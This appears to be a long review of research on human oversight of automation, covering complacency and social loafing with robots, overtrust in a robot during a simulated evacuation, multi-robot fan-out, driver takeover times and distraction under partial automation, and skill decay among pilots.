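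The pictures were blurred except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, which let the researchers record how much of each board the student uncovered. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five defects that the robot missed, while those working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of each board and spent about the same time on each picture, which fell from 19 seconds at the start to 11 seconds by the end. Both groups also said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task.

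Cymek and colleagues conclude that the students who worked after the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they uncovered. The researchers cite a study in which most pilots looked at the flight mode display but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

The evidence is modest. The p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.07. The statistical tests of search effort left out the last 80 pictures, where the misses occurred, although the averages there were similar. Practice might also explain part of the difference. By the time the robot first missed a defect, students working alone had found dozens of unmarked defects, while those working after the robot had not seen one. The students working after the robot may have been less skilled at spotting defects rather than less attentive.

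The experiment also does not show that the robot's physical presence mattered. The arm was behind a partition and only simulated inspecting the boards, and no group saw the same marks attributed to ordinary software.

The robot and student together worked well even though the students were less attentive. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, so a student who accepted those marks and found 3.3 of the remaining five would miss 1.7. Students working alone found about 80% of defects, which would leave about 19 undetected. If the students working after the robot had noticed as much as those working alone, they would have missed only 0.8. The loss of attention therefore roughly doubled the number of missed defects, but that number was still far lower than without the robot.

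### Social loafing and complacency

Cymek and colleagues designed their experiment to look for social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone. People loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their partner performs well, and when their own work duplicates the partner's. In an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey, two people checked chemical products one after the other. When the second person found that their partner made almost no errors, they checked less and less, and missed more defects than people who checked alone.

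Complacency can look the same as social loafing, but it doesn't require a team. It means checking a machine too little given its risk of failure. Social loafing means working less hard than one would alone, and it may be harmless if the partner is good enough. Ben would be loafing if he checked fewer boxes because nobody could tell whether he or the robot arm had let a mistake through. He would be complacent if he checked too few because he believed the arm never erred. Recording each worker's missed errors separately might stop the loafing without changing his belief about the arm.

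Neither social loafing nor complacency fits the circuit-board result well. Social loafing should reduce effort, but the students' measured effort did not differ. Complacency usually appears when people have other tasks to do, and these students had none. An earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis found even less sign of loafing. People worked alone, with another person or with a robot to fill gift bags with cotton balls. Their output and mistakes did not differ, although they tended to report less effort with the robot. Cymek and colleagues point out that people who know they are being observed may loaf less than they would at work, so these experiments could understate the problem.

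### Correcting a robot arm

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied people who could intervene before a robot made a mistake. Sixty participants each watched a real robot arm place 64 coloured shapes in holes, and could push it towards the correct hole whenever they chose. Without help, the better version of the arm would have succeeded 75% of the time and the worse version 25%.

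People missed more corrections that the worse arm needed and made more corrections that the better arm didn't need. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust the better arm too much to make needed corrections and would correct the worse arm needlessly because they distrusted it. People also reacted to smaller deviations by the better arm when it took a direct path or one that made its destination clear early.

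Fatigue is one possible explanation, because people had to make each correction by hand, and the worse arm needed 48 corrections in 64 placements while the better arm needed only 16. People might also have given up on an arm that kept failing, although the researchers had told them that the arm was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often.

The experiment suggests that oversight can also weaken when a machine fails too often. A warehouse that buys a poor robot arm and relies on a worker to correct it may get fewer corrections than it expects. These results do not refute the research on complacency, because even the better arm failed in one placement out of four. Participants had no chance to get used to an arm that almost never failed, and they had no other work to do.

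*Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) studied how people reacted to a robot's errors outside the laboratory. They reacted to 98% of the errors, after an average of 19 seconds, although the time varied widely. A reaction after 19 seconds would often be too late to stop a robot arm from dropping a box. When errors followed one another, people physically stepped in to help in 69% of interactions. In 46%, they disengaged, for example by looking at a phone or walking away, so some must have done both. The last two percentages match nine and six out of 13 interactions, so the true rates could be very different.

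### Following a robot that has already made a mistake

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot's directions in an apparent emergency. Participants expected to follow a robot to a meeting room and read an article there. An experimenter secretly controlled the robot, which led some of them straight to the room and others by a poor route. While they read, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the fire alarm. When the participants opened the door, they found the robot pointing towards a different exit from the one they had come in by, contradicting an emergency exit sign.

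All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it perform badly. The researchers then tested more serious robot failures with new participants. In one version, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

Wagner (2018), in *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon*, combines the main experiment and the extra tests. Of the 29 people who had seen the robot make a mistake, 27 followed it or stood by it, as did all 13 who had not. Robinette gave R&D World a different count for the same 42 people: 37 followed the robot, two waited with it, and three took the marked exit. The difference of one person doesn't affect the conclusion.

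The main objection is that the participants may have trusted the experimenters rather than the robot. A university was unlikely to let volunteers walk into a real fire, so they had reason to think that following its robot was safe. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers raised similar explanations, including that people may have thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Wagner adds that several participants dismissed the risk as part of the experiment. Others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger.

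However, the lack of real danger does not explain everything. Wagner also describes online experiments in which people had to find the exit of a simulated maze in time for their character to survive. They were in no danger either, yet a robot's bad guidance in one maze halved the share who chose to follow it in the next. One difference is that the researchers asked the online participants whether they wanted the robot's help. In the smoke-filled hallway, many people looked almost entirely at the robot and never noticed the exit sign, so they may not have realised they had a choice.

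Wagner also mentions a study of people who did not know they were taking part in an experiment. A robot asked to enter a locked student dormitory. Fifteen people identified it as a possible bomb threat, and 13 of them let it in anyway. They had no experimenter to trust, but holding a door open is a courtesy, which differs from relying on a robot for one's own safety.

A better test would replace the robot with a plain arrow in the same hallway for some participants. If just as many people followed the arrow, the original result would show how people behave in an unfamiliar building during an experiment, and would reveal little about robots. The test would also need more participants. Even if the robot's earlier mistakes had made one person in ten unwilling to follow it, there would still have been about a one-in-four chance that all 13 people in that group of the main experiment followed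 it. Making the emergency more convincing is harder. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes a virtual-reality version, but people wearing a headset also know there is no fire.

Nobody had asked the participants to supervise the robot, so the experiment is relevant to oversight mainly as an example of a commission error. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the researchers could stop people from following the robot only by having it make errors during the emergency itself. People may therefore treat a mistake in one task as irrelevant to the next. For example, a worker who has seen a robot arm drop bottles might still accept its reading of a label.

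### Eyes, arrows and human-like design

*Overtrusting robots* argues, but does not show experimentally, that human-like robots invite a different kind of trust than a robot arm in a car factory does. Experiments on one human-like feature, a pair of eyes, have found clearer effects on attention than on trust.

In *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026) ran the same experiment twice, with 42 people each time. An industrial robot arm reached towards one of six coloured squares, and participants predicted which one as quickly as they could. A screen on the robot showed abstract eyes looking at the target, arrows pointing to it, or nothing. In two of the 38 movements, the eyes or arrows indicated the wrong square.

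When the eyes were reliable, people looked at the correct square sooner and predicted the movement faster than people who saw no cue. The misleading eyes and arrows delayed people's attention and slowed their responses, but performance largely recovered once the cues were correct again. Trust mostly followed the same course, growing at first, falling after the errors and then recovering.

Similar eyes on a warehouse arm might help a worker see that the arm was about to reach into the wrong bin. But if the display was wrong, it could draw her gaze away from where the arm was going. The participants only had to predict where the arm would go, not judge whether the movement was correct or stop it, so their faster predictions do not show that eyes would improve oversight.

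People also have to know what such cues mean. In the team's earlier study, *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, the researchers did not tell participants that the cues predicted the arm's movements. Nine people noticed that the cues had been misleading, while 16 did not. Of the 28 people who saw eyes or arrows, 20 said they used them only sometimes or never.

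Participants in that study also rated how human-like the robot looked, from 0 to 100. The average was 12 with eyes and 9 with no cue, a difference that was not statistically significant. The eyes therefore seem to have signalled direction without making the robot look human. A robot with a face, a voice and a name might affect trust differently.

### What a failure does to the partnership

A failure can also make people less willing to help a robot later. Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, using a simulated robot in a computer game. Fifty-four people each played twice, moving boxes out of a house with the robot's help. For half of them, the robot broke eight boxes in the second game and put four others in the wrong place.

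Average trust in the failing robot fell from 4.1 to 1.4 on a five-point scale. People also took 30 seconds to respond when it called for help, up from 15 in the first game. In the group whose robot kept working, response times fell from 12 seconds to 7. The times varied greatly between people, and the failures did not significantly change how often people asked the robot for help.

Slow responses could be a serious problem for the unattended arm. If the arm performed badly in the morning, its remote worker might leave it waiting in the afternoon, even if a technician had fixed the fault at lunchtime. But the players' slower responses may have been sensible, because helping a robot that breaks boxes is a poor use of time. The experiment did not include a period after the robot had recovered, so it could not show whether people would go on neglecting it for too long.

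Lower trust does not always lead people to stop relying on a robot. In another of the online maze experiments that Wagner describes, participants could earn a bonus for finding the exit quickly. Many who had received bad guidance said they no longer trusted the robot but followed it again, because they thought a poor guide was better than none. This limits what studies of trust ratings can show about oversight. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*, for example, found that people trusted robots less when the robots made errors, and that the effect was larger for a robot that handled objects than for one that moved around. That doesn't mean people would watch the object-handling robot more closely.

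Working with a robot does not necessarily free up people's attention. *When robots reshape teams* compared all-human search-and-rescue teams with teams that included a robot. The robot did not reduce the workload of the safety officers or mission commanders, and the two kinds of team did not differ in the number of victims they found.

### Supervising several robots

An employer with reliable robots may want one person to supervise many of them. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, offer a way to estimate how many a person can handle. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. The number of robots that one person can operate at once is called fan-out:

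fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose an unattended robot arm can work for nine minutes before it needs one minute of help. Its fan-out is 9 ÷ 1 + 1, or 10. The operator helps the first arm for a minute, spends a minute on each of the other nine, and returns to the first just as it needs help again, so ten arms take up all her time.

Interaction time is hard to measure because an observer can't see the thinking that takes up much of it. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood calculate it by rearranging the equation. If the arms run for nine minutes but an operator can keep only seven of them working, each interaction must really take a minute and a half. Olsen and Goodrich expect interactions to take more effort as the number of robots grows, since the operator has to remember what each one was doing.

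The estimate also assumes that the arms need help one at a time. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) criticises the assumption that an operator switches between robots in sequence under ideal conditions, with no false alarms. If a network fault stopped all ten arms at once, the operator would reach the last one after nine minutes, and the average wait would be four and a half minutes.

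Arms that fail independently will also sometimes stop at the same time by chance. The table gives the long-run averages if the time between stops and the time needed for help follow exponential distributions with means of nine minutes and one minute, and the operator can help only one arm at a time.

| Arms | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for help | Arms working at any moment |
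|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 0.5 minutes | 4.3 |
| 10 | 83% | 2.0 minutes | 7.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 5.3 minutes | 8.8 |

If the ten arms stopped strictly in turn, nine would be working at any moment, but because they stop at random, an average of only 7.5 are. Two or more are stopped about 65% of the time, so there is usually at least one arm waiting for the operator. Adding five arms raises the average number working by only 1.3, because the operator is already close to her limit.

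Average waits are a poor guide if a robot arm keeps moving after something has gone wrong, or if robotic vehicles have stopped in traffic. In those cases, the employer needs to plan for the longest acceptable wait.

Fan-out can also look high when performance is measured poorly. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a robot may seem to be making good progress while it heads into a dead end. Similarly, if a warehouse measured only picks per minute, an arm that quickly packed the wrong bottles would have a long neglect time. The formula would then give a high fan-out, implying that the arm's operator could handle more arms when she should be checking this one more often.

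*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model for estimating how many robots one person can keep running, and reports that it is more accurate than earlier models. But even an accurate limit is too high if the person also has to look for errors that the robots do not report. In the example above, if she needs 20 minutes of every hour for random checks, she has time for at most six arms, even if no two arms need help at the same moment.

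## Driving studies of attention and taking back control

Researchers have studied how people take back control of cars far more than how they take back control of other robots. In experiments, drivers usually act within about three seconds of a warning or hazard, but that time doesn't show whether they did the right thing. On real roads, some drivers pay less attention after a few weeks with a car that steers itself, although the evidence comes from small groups. Studies have not shown convincingly that such cars crash more or less often than other cars with modern safety systems.

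### What each level asks of the driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from level 0 (none) to level 5.

| Level | What the car does | What the driver has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controls either speed or steering | Everything else |
| 2, partial | Controls both speed and steering | Watch the road throughout and be ready to step in at once |
| 3, conditional | Also watches the road, and asks the driver to take over when it reaches its limits | Respond to the request, but otherwise free to do something else |
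| 4, high | Drives without needing anyone to step in, within a certain area or set of conditions | Nothing within those limits |
| 5, full | Drives anywhere, in all conditions | Nothing |

Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap behind the car in front, is level 1 when used alone. Volvo's Pilot Assist, Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are level 2. Waymo's driverless taxis in several US cities are level 4.

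The levels describe what the driver and the car are each responsible for, not how well the car drives. A level 2 car might complete a motorway journey without a mistake, but its driver should still watch the road. Reading a message on the way is therefore overreliance in a level 2 car, though it would be ordinary use in a level 3 car.

The level 2 driver, like the worker beside the watched arm, has to notice problems herself. The level 3 driver is more like the remote worker who waits for the unattended arm to signal that it needs help. But the arm can usually wait a few minutes for a response, while the car may need one within a few seconds.

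### How a takeover works

A driver might be reading on her phone when her level 3 car, travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres per second), detects a broken-down lorry in its lane seven seconds ahead and sounds a warning. She has to look up at the road, put the phone down, and move her hands to the wheel and her feet to the pedals. She also has to work out what is wrong, check whether the next lane is free, and choose between braking and steering. These steps can overlap, so she may be holding the wheel before she knows what is wrong.

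Researchers time several of these steps, including when the driver first looks away from the phone and when their hands reach the wheel. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) defines takeover time as the time from the warning or critical event until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The seven seconds before the car reaches the lorry are called the time budget.

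A car can also fail without a warning, for example by following a faded lane marking towards a barrier. The driver then has to notice the error before taking any of the other steps. This is a particular risk at level 2, where the driver is responsible for detecting hazards and the car may not detect its own error.

### What changes takeover time

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which gave 520 average takeover times for different conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Much of this range reflects differences in what researchers asked people to do. In one of the faster experiments, people took 0.87 seconds to brake for a bright red stop sign. In the slowest, they took almost 20 seconds, but the car had given them a 60-second countdown.

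The table shows the average differences between conditions within the same study.

| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget rather than shorter | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device rather than not | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Hands-free visual activity rather than no other activity | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand rather than alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
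| Second takeover rather than first | 1.00 second faster |
| Warning rather than no warning | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Warning by sound rather than by sight alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The results for closed eyes and warning sounds come from five or fewer studies each, so they are less certain than the others.

How quickly drivers take back control seems to depend more on what they are doing with their hands than on whether they are looking at something else. Zhang and colleagues mention another of their experiments, in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to notice and understand the warning. The size of the effect is less clear. In their statistical model, which controlled for other conditions, holding a device added only about 0.6 seconds.

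In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part under more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. A driver on a real road might face her first takeover after months of trouble-free driving, and would probably be slower than the average across these studies suggests.

Comparing results across studies can also mislead. When researchers compared takeovers with and without a warning within one study, warnings made people faster. Across studies, however, average takeover times were longer with a warning (2.75 seconds) than without one (2.40 seconds), because researchers mostly left out warnings when they studied level 2, where participants were supposed to be watching the road already.

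Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. People may respond less urgently in a simulator because they cannot get hurt, but they may also be more alert because they expect something to happen. Zhang and colleagues think simulator studies are more reliable for identifying which conditions slow people down than for measuring exactly how many seconds people take to respond.

### Why a fast takeover may not be a safe one

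Many studies record a takeover as soon as the driver turns the wheel by two degrees or presses the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A driver who jerks the wheel towards an occupied lane can therefore have a short takeover time. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which people responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard, especially when they had little time or a heavy mental workload.

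People also respond quickly because the situation is dangerous. Zhang and colleagues summarise an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which gives average takeover times for four common time budgets.

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds | 1.86 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 1.95 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 3.31 seconds |
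| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds | 3.96 seconds |

Drivers given seven seconds to take back control took almost three times as long as those given three, but still had about twice as much time left. Drivers with time to spare often use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seating position. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that designers should aim to give drivers enough time, for example with longer-range sensors, and not just to make them react faster.

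A driver can still be too slow. If the lorry were only five seconds away, the car would have 150 metres left. A driver who swerved after 1.5 seconds without checking the next lane could hit another car. A driver who looked first and braked hard after 2.5 seconds would have 75 metres left, enough to stop on a dry road. A driver who had to put down a phone and braked after four seconds would have only 30 metres left and, even braking hard (8 metres per second squared), would hit the lorry at about 74 km/h.

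Researchers can judge the quality of a takeover by measuring how hard the driver braked or steered and how close the car came to a collision, and by checking whether the driver understood the scene. A driver who recognised hazards as slowly as the people using automated driving in the Macquarie University study might take the wheel promptly without knowing where the danger was.

Average times also give little information about the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues found that times varied more between drivers in conditions with longer average times. Suppose takeover times average three seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 2% of takeovers would then take longer than seven seconds. If the average rose to four seconds and the standard deviation to two, about 8%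 would.

The slowest responses in real driving may be worse than the data suggest, because a driver who never responds has no takeover time and is left out of the average. Earlier reviews suggested that a distracted driver needs at least seven seconds to take back control, or that ten seconds is enough. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe time budget, because average times cannot show how likely a crash is.

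### How attention changes over weeks of use

Most takeover experiments begin with a warning or hazard, so they don't show how often drivers stop watching in ordinary use. To study that, researchers have lent people cars fitted with cameras. Much of this work comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by car insurers, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

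In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent Volvo S90s to 29 people around Boston for four weeks each. The drivers could use Pilot Assist, use adaptive cruise control alone or drive manually. Volvo's software changed twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. They measured the share of time drivers spent on distracting activities that used the hands, such as eating, grooming, or using a phone or the car's controls. The table shows the results on motorways and similar roads.

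| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

At first, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. By the second fortnight they were more distracted with it, which fits the idea that complacency takes time to develop. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start.

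The kind of distraction differed between the groups. In group A, time spent handling a phone while using Pilot Assist rose from 1.3% to 6.3%, and time with both hands off the wheel rose from 0.5% to 6.2%. In group B, phone handling fell from 0.6% to zero, and drivers almost always kept at least one hand on the wheel. Their distraction rose because they spent more time on activities such as eating and grooming, which a measure of phone use alone would not have captured.

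IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that all three groups in the trial did distracting things more often with Pilot Assist than without it. The detailed figures only partly support this. Weighting each fortnight's percentages by the hours driven gives a distraction rate over the whole month of about 11% for both group A and group B with Pilot Assist, compared with about 14% for group A and 12% for group B when driving manually. Only group C was clearly more distracted with Pilot Assist over the month.

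The increases in groups A and B are also based on very little driving. In the second fortnight, the ten people in group B used Pilot Assist on these roads for about 36 minutes in total, so their 24.7% amounts to around nine minutes of distraction. A single long distraction, such as eating lunch at the wheel, could have changed the result. Group C used Pilot Assist for almost 26 hours, so its figures are more reliable, but its members had to do more motorway driving to qualify and their training emphasised the system's benefits. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether the new software caused the difference.

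Another difficulty is that drivers chose when to switch on Pilot Assist. Someone who wanted to eat might have switched it on for that reason, and might otherwise have eaten while driving manually. The researchers also recorded what drivers did but not where they looked, so a driver who ate an apple with her eyes on the road counted as distracted.

In a second IIHS and MIT study, which also looked at glances, fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month, covering just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot. The car reminded them to pay attention when it didn't detect their hands on the wheel. IIHS reports that the drivers learned to stop the reminders before they escalated. During reminders and in the ten seconds before and after, the drivers also more often looked away from the road, took both hands off the wheel and did other things.

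Some of the drivers had learned to do what the car required without watching the road more. But these measurements cover only the periods around reminders, so they don't establish how attentive the drivers were for the rest of the month. About half the reminders appeared when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

It is also unclear whether automated steering is the main cause of distraction. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier trial in which Volvo drivers were less likely to be disengaged when using adaptive cruise control than when driving manually. In the same trial, drivers of a Range Rover Evoque were more likely to look at or pick up a phone while using cruise control, and became substantially more likely to do so as they grew familiar with it.

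### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Greater distraction may not lead to more crashes if the car prevents enough of them by itself. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked for this benefit in police records from 17 US states. She compared Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation to similar cars with only crash-avoidance systems, which brake or steer briefly in an emergency.

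On motorways and similar roads, Nissan cars with partial automation had a 26% lower rate of rear-end crashes than those with automatic emergency braking alone. But the rate was 43% lower on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use partial automation. Something other than its use must therefore explain at least part of the difference, perhaps the habits of people who paid extra for the system.

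Crashes in which a car left its lane followed a similar pattern. The Nissans with partial automation had a lower rate of these crashes on slow roads too, and their advantage on motorways was greater in the dark, so better headlights may have contributed. Among the BMWs, those with partial automation had an 11% lower rate on motorways, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data were compatible with anything from a 32% reduction to a 17% increase.

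Cicchino found no convincing evidence of a safety benefit, but her results aren't evidence of harm either. She knew which cars had partial automation, but not whether it was on when they crashed. If drivers used it for only a small part of their journeys, even a large effect in either direction might not show up in the totals. The cars were also early designs, from the 2013 to 2019 model years.

Any benefit would be small as a share of all crashes. Cicchino calculates that only 6% of crashes reported to US police in 2021 happened on interstate highways and were of the types that partial automation might prevent. If drivers used it for half their time on those highways, it could prevent at most 3% of reported crashes, and crash-avoidance systems already prevent some of those.

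In two fatal crashes in February and March 2024, Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles, one in San Antonio and the other in Philadelphia. According to CNN (2026), neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered to avoid the collisions. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system had contributed to both crashes. The Philadelphia driver was also intoxicated, so we can't tell from that crash in particular what an attentive, sober driver would have done.

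### Whether the middle degree is the most dangerous

Such cases support a common argument that the middle levels of automation are the most dangerous. A person driving manually stays attentive because she has to steer, and a passenger in a level 4 taxi has no need to pay attention. But a level 2 driver has little to do and must still be ready to act within seconds.

IIHS has found a clear reduction in crashes at level 4 automation but none at level 2. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared crashes involving highly automated vehicles with those involving human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. That figure comes from 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles,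 according to Carrier Management (2026).

However, the two results are not directly comparable. Waymo's cars carry different sensors and work in a few cities, while Cicchino studied privately owned cars on motorways across 17 states. She also compared them with cars that already had crash-avoidance systems, a harder standard to beat than human drivers in general. The argument holds only if level 2 is less safe than both level 4 and manual driving. Even if level 4 is safer than level 2, level 2 could still be as safe as manual driving.

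In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, the estimated takeover time was shorter at level 2 of automation (1.62 seconds) than at level 3 and above (2.15 seconds), probably in part because level 2 participants were already watching the road. Cicchino also cites a field study in which Cadillac drivers were less likely to brake hard with partial automation than when driving manually in similar conditions. But participants in a short experiment may watch the road more consistently than owners do after a year.

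Many owners say they do step in early. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and its more ambitious Full Self-Driving Beta, which is also at level 2. They often said they switched the automation off because they expected it to fail, for example at a difficult turn or in bad weather. Some also said they had become complacent. Nordhoff recruited them through online forums, and 91% were men, so they were probably keener and better informed than most drivers. The automation's frequent mistakes may also have kept them alert, much as frequent alarms would give Bainbridge's operators more practice.

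CollisionWeek's *IIHS Reports Many People Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving* (2022) describes a broader survey in which regular users of systems from Cadillac, Nissan and Tesla often treated their cars as fully self-driving.

Some level 2 systems have shared steering, which means they stay on when the driver adjusts the steering, while others switch off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes an online survey of 1,260 owners. Those whose cars had shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would drive hands-free in nerve-racking conditions. The owners only said what they would do, and buyers of different makes may differ in other ways. But if the result holds on the road, two cars at the same level could pose quite different risks.

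The car's reliability also matters. Suppose manual drivers crash twice per million miles, and a level 2 car makes 50 mistakes over the same distance that would each cause a crash if nobody stepped in. If the driver causes no crashes of her own while supervising, the level 2 car is more dangerous than manual driving only if she misses more than two of the 50 mistakes, or 4%. If the car made only five such mistakes, she would have to miss more than 40% of them.

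The most dangerous car would therefore be one that drives well enough that its driver stops paying attention but still makes many serious mistakes. Improving a car could make it more dangerous for a while, if attention fell faster than the number of mistakes. A car's SAE level does not show whether it has reached this stage, and the crash studies so far have not measured drivers' attention and the car's mistakes together.

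Like Bainbridge's argument, this one applies to other robots mainly when they cannot stop safely. A robot truck carrying a heavy load down a ramp is more like a car on a motorway than a warehouse arm is. Stopping suddenly could tip the load, and the worker may have only seconds to choose a better response.

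## Studies of skill retention under automation

An operator who notices a robot's failure in time still has to know how to do the work. People lose skills they stop using, and they seem to lose thinking skills faster than physical ones. Researchers are less certain how much skill working professionals lose when a machine takes over part of their job. Most studies of airline pilots tested each pilot only once, and studies of doctors who used AI have produced conflicting results. The main evidence on robots comes from surgery, where some trainees get too little practice to learn the skill at all.

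### Three losses that look alike

Suppose a robot arm stops halfway through an order, and the worker who finishes the order packs a lamp so badly that it breaks. She may have packed by hand for ten years and lost the skill after two years of watching the arm. She may have joined after the arm was installed and never learned to pack. Or she may pack well but not have known that the arm had already put the lamp's padding in another box.

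A colleague could solve the last problem with a single sentence. Restoring a faded skill takes practice, and learning a new one takes full training.

Each loss also needs different evidence. To show that a skill has faded, researchers have to test the same people before and after a period of relying on the machine. To show that novices fail to acquire a skill, they can compare people who learned with and without the machine. To show that someone doesn't know the current state of the work, they can question her at the moment of takeover, as in the experiments on situation awareness.

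Gan and Gan suggest that an expert may also keep the skill but defer to the machine. They note that studies of pilots and doctors have found weaker performance without the machine but have not isolated the cause.

### How fast unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from studies that tested people some time after they had learned a task and stopped doing it. It measured the loss of skill in standard deviations of the test scores. A loss of one standard deviation means that the average person scored lower than about 84% of people had straight after training.

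| Time without practice | Results | Average loss (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | None |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | 1.27 |

Arthur and colleagues conclude that people lose more skill the longer they go without practice, and report a correlation of −0.51 between the length of the gap and performance. Without the first row, which covers only 45 people, the correlation is about −0.07. The rows come from different studies of different tasks, so they don't track how one group's skill declined. They show that people forget a good deal, but give little indication of how quickly.

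*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. It found that people who stopped using a skill lost half their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), which appears to be an earlier version of the same analysis, estimated that people lose all of their initial gains after one to two and a half years.

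Skill loss also depends on the kind of task. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 0.75 standard deviations for physical tasks, which need strength or coordination, and 1.15 for cognitive tasks, which need problem-solving or decisions. Differences in scoring may explain some of this gap, but only about 0.1 of the 0.4. People lost much more accuracy (1.00) than speed (0.32), and researchers scored 87% of the cognitive results on accuracy, compared with 72% of the physical ones.

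*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, also linked greater losses to longer disuse and heavier cognitive demands. The two analyses disagree about tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, such as a pre-flight check. The 1998 analysis by Arthur and colleagues found that people retained these better than continuous tasks, such as tracking a target, while the other analysis found the opposite. Arthur and colleagues suspect that their result is misleading, because 85 of their 120 results for continuous tasks came from tasks that were also cognitive. The disagreement matters to operators because restarting a robot arm often means following fixed steps that nobody has used for months.

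These averages may not fit a worker who oversees a robot. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the 1998 results, and the typical participant had only just learned the task. A former picker with ten years' experience might forget more slowly. Participants also stopped doing the task completely, and Arthur and colleagues left out studies in which people rehearsed it mentally. A worker who watches a robot arm pack boxes all day may keep some of the skill by thinking through what she would do.

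### What airline pilots keep and lose

Pilots are a better test of skill retention under automation, because they continue to fly while automation does much of the work. An older study, by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), measured skill loss after pilots stopped flying altogether, not under automation. The researchers trained pilots to a good standard and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but were significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

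In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying. Each pilot spent about five hours in a realistic simulator. The researchers removed different kinds of automation in turn and counted the errors that would matter on a real flight, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

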